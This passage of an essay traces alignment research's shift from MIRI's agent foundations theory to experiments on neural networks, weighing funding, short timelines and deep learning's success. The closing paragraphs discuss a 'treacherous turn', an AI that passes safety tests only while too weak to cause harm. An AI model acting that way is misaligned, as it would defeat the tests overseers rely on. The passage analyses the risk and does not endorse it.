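This verdict applied to the project that began in 2017, not to agent foundations. MIRI had said in 2018 that its older theoretical problems remained a major focus, and the 2020 report describes new work of that kind, including infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed. It is a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world. The theorems about pessimistic agents and Kosoy's earlier theorem about delegation did not cover cases where the true world is missing from the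 hypotheses.

When MIRI's leaders gave up the project, they were still pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment and had not decided that experiments on neural networks were the answer. The project had also relied heavily on software experiments.

### What caused the change

One explanation is that the theorems did not transfer to real systems. Dewey's search for examples supports this, and so does a comment on Ngo (2026), *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. The commenter, who says they came up with the main result of a well-known agent foundations paper, sees little connection between the field and the alignment of current AI, but values it as enjoyable mathematics and philosophy. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, replies to similar doubts that physics also looked too complicated for simple laws before Newton. People find it hard to tell whether a subject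 is really messy or they just don't understand it yet.

Alignment research turned to experiments when deep learning produced general-purpose systems on which people could test ideas about alignment. The gap between theory and practice does not explain the timing, because AIXI was just as far from any real machine in 2005. The earlier theorists had also followed the AI research of their time. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes how work on AI risk in the 2000s borrowed from decision theory and probability at a time when AI researchers were coming to model their systems as rational agents that maximize expected value. Trained networks fitted that model less well.

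Many researchers also came to think that they had little time left. This belief favoured experiments only for people who also thought that neural networks could be aligned. If they expected human-level AI in six years, they had a good reason to study the systems that might turn into it. But in 2018 the same belief in short timelines led MIRI to call for haste in finding an alternative to those systems.

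Ngo puts more weight on funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and almost $10 million to university groups, compared with $3.75 million to MIRI. Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy followed prestige and relied on the opinions of researchers who did not yet take the risks seriously. That description may fit some of the outside reviewers, but it does not fit the four advisers, who had just written a paper about the risks.

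Funding probably explains why theory became such a small part of a growing field, but it doesn't explain MIRI's slow progress. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy provided over $4 million of its support that year.

Deep learning's success was probably the main cause of the shift, since the other explanations partly depend on it. It widened the gap between the theorems and the leading AI systems, made short timelines more believable, and gave funders new laboratories to support.

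### What experiments have and have not delivered

Human feedback turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that usually follow instructions. Some people find the results very reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple is a programme director at ARIA, the agency that in 2023 had hoped to base safety on mathematical models of the world. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The Transformer article itself is less optimistic.

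The same success made AI more useful and profitable. Ngo argues that alignment researchers helped speed up the development they were worried about, because ChatGPT was based largely on InstructGPT and a related project that some of them had joined for safety reasons. Christiano has said he doesn't think human feedback mattered very much to ChatGPT's success. Ngo considers this implausible, given how strongly people preferred InstructGPT's answers.

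Experiments have not yet shown how a much more capable model would behave. In his 2017 essay, Dewey expected at least some informative failures to happen early, in weaker systems, where researchers who cared about alignment could notice and respond to them.

But he was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not appear in earlier systems. One was what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", which happens only when an AI has a wide range of abilities and can reason very powerfully.

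An AI system might pass every safety test only because it is too weak to cause harm, just as a water heater might pass because its heating element is too weak to boil the water. The heater's results would no longer apply once somebody fitted a stronger element. Soares and Fallenstein had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote in 2014 that testing was not enough. Their own research has not solved it either, because no known theorem about ideal agents covers today's large neural networks.
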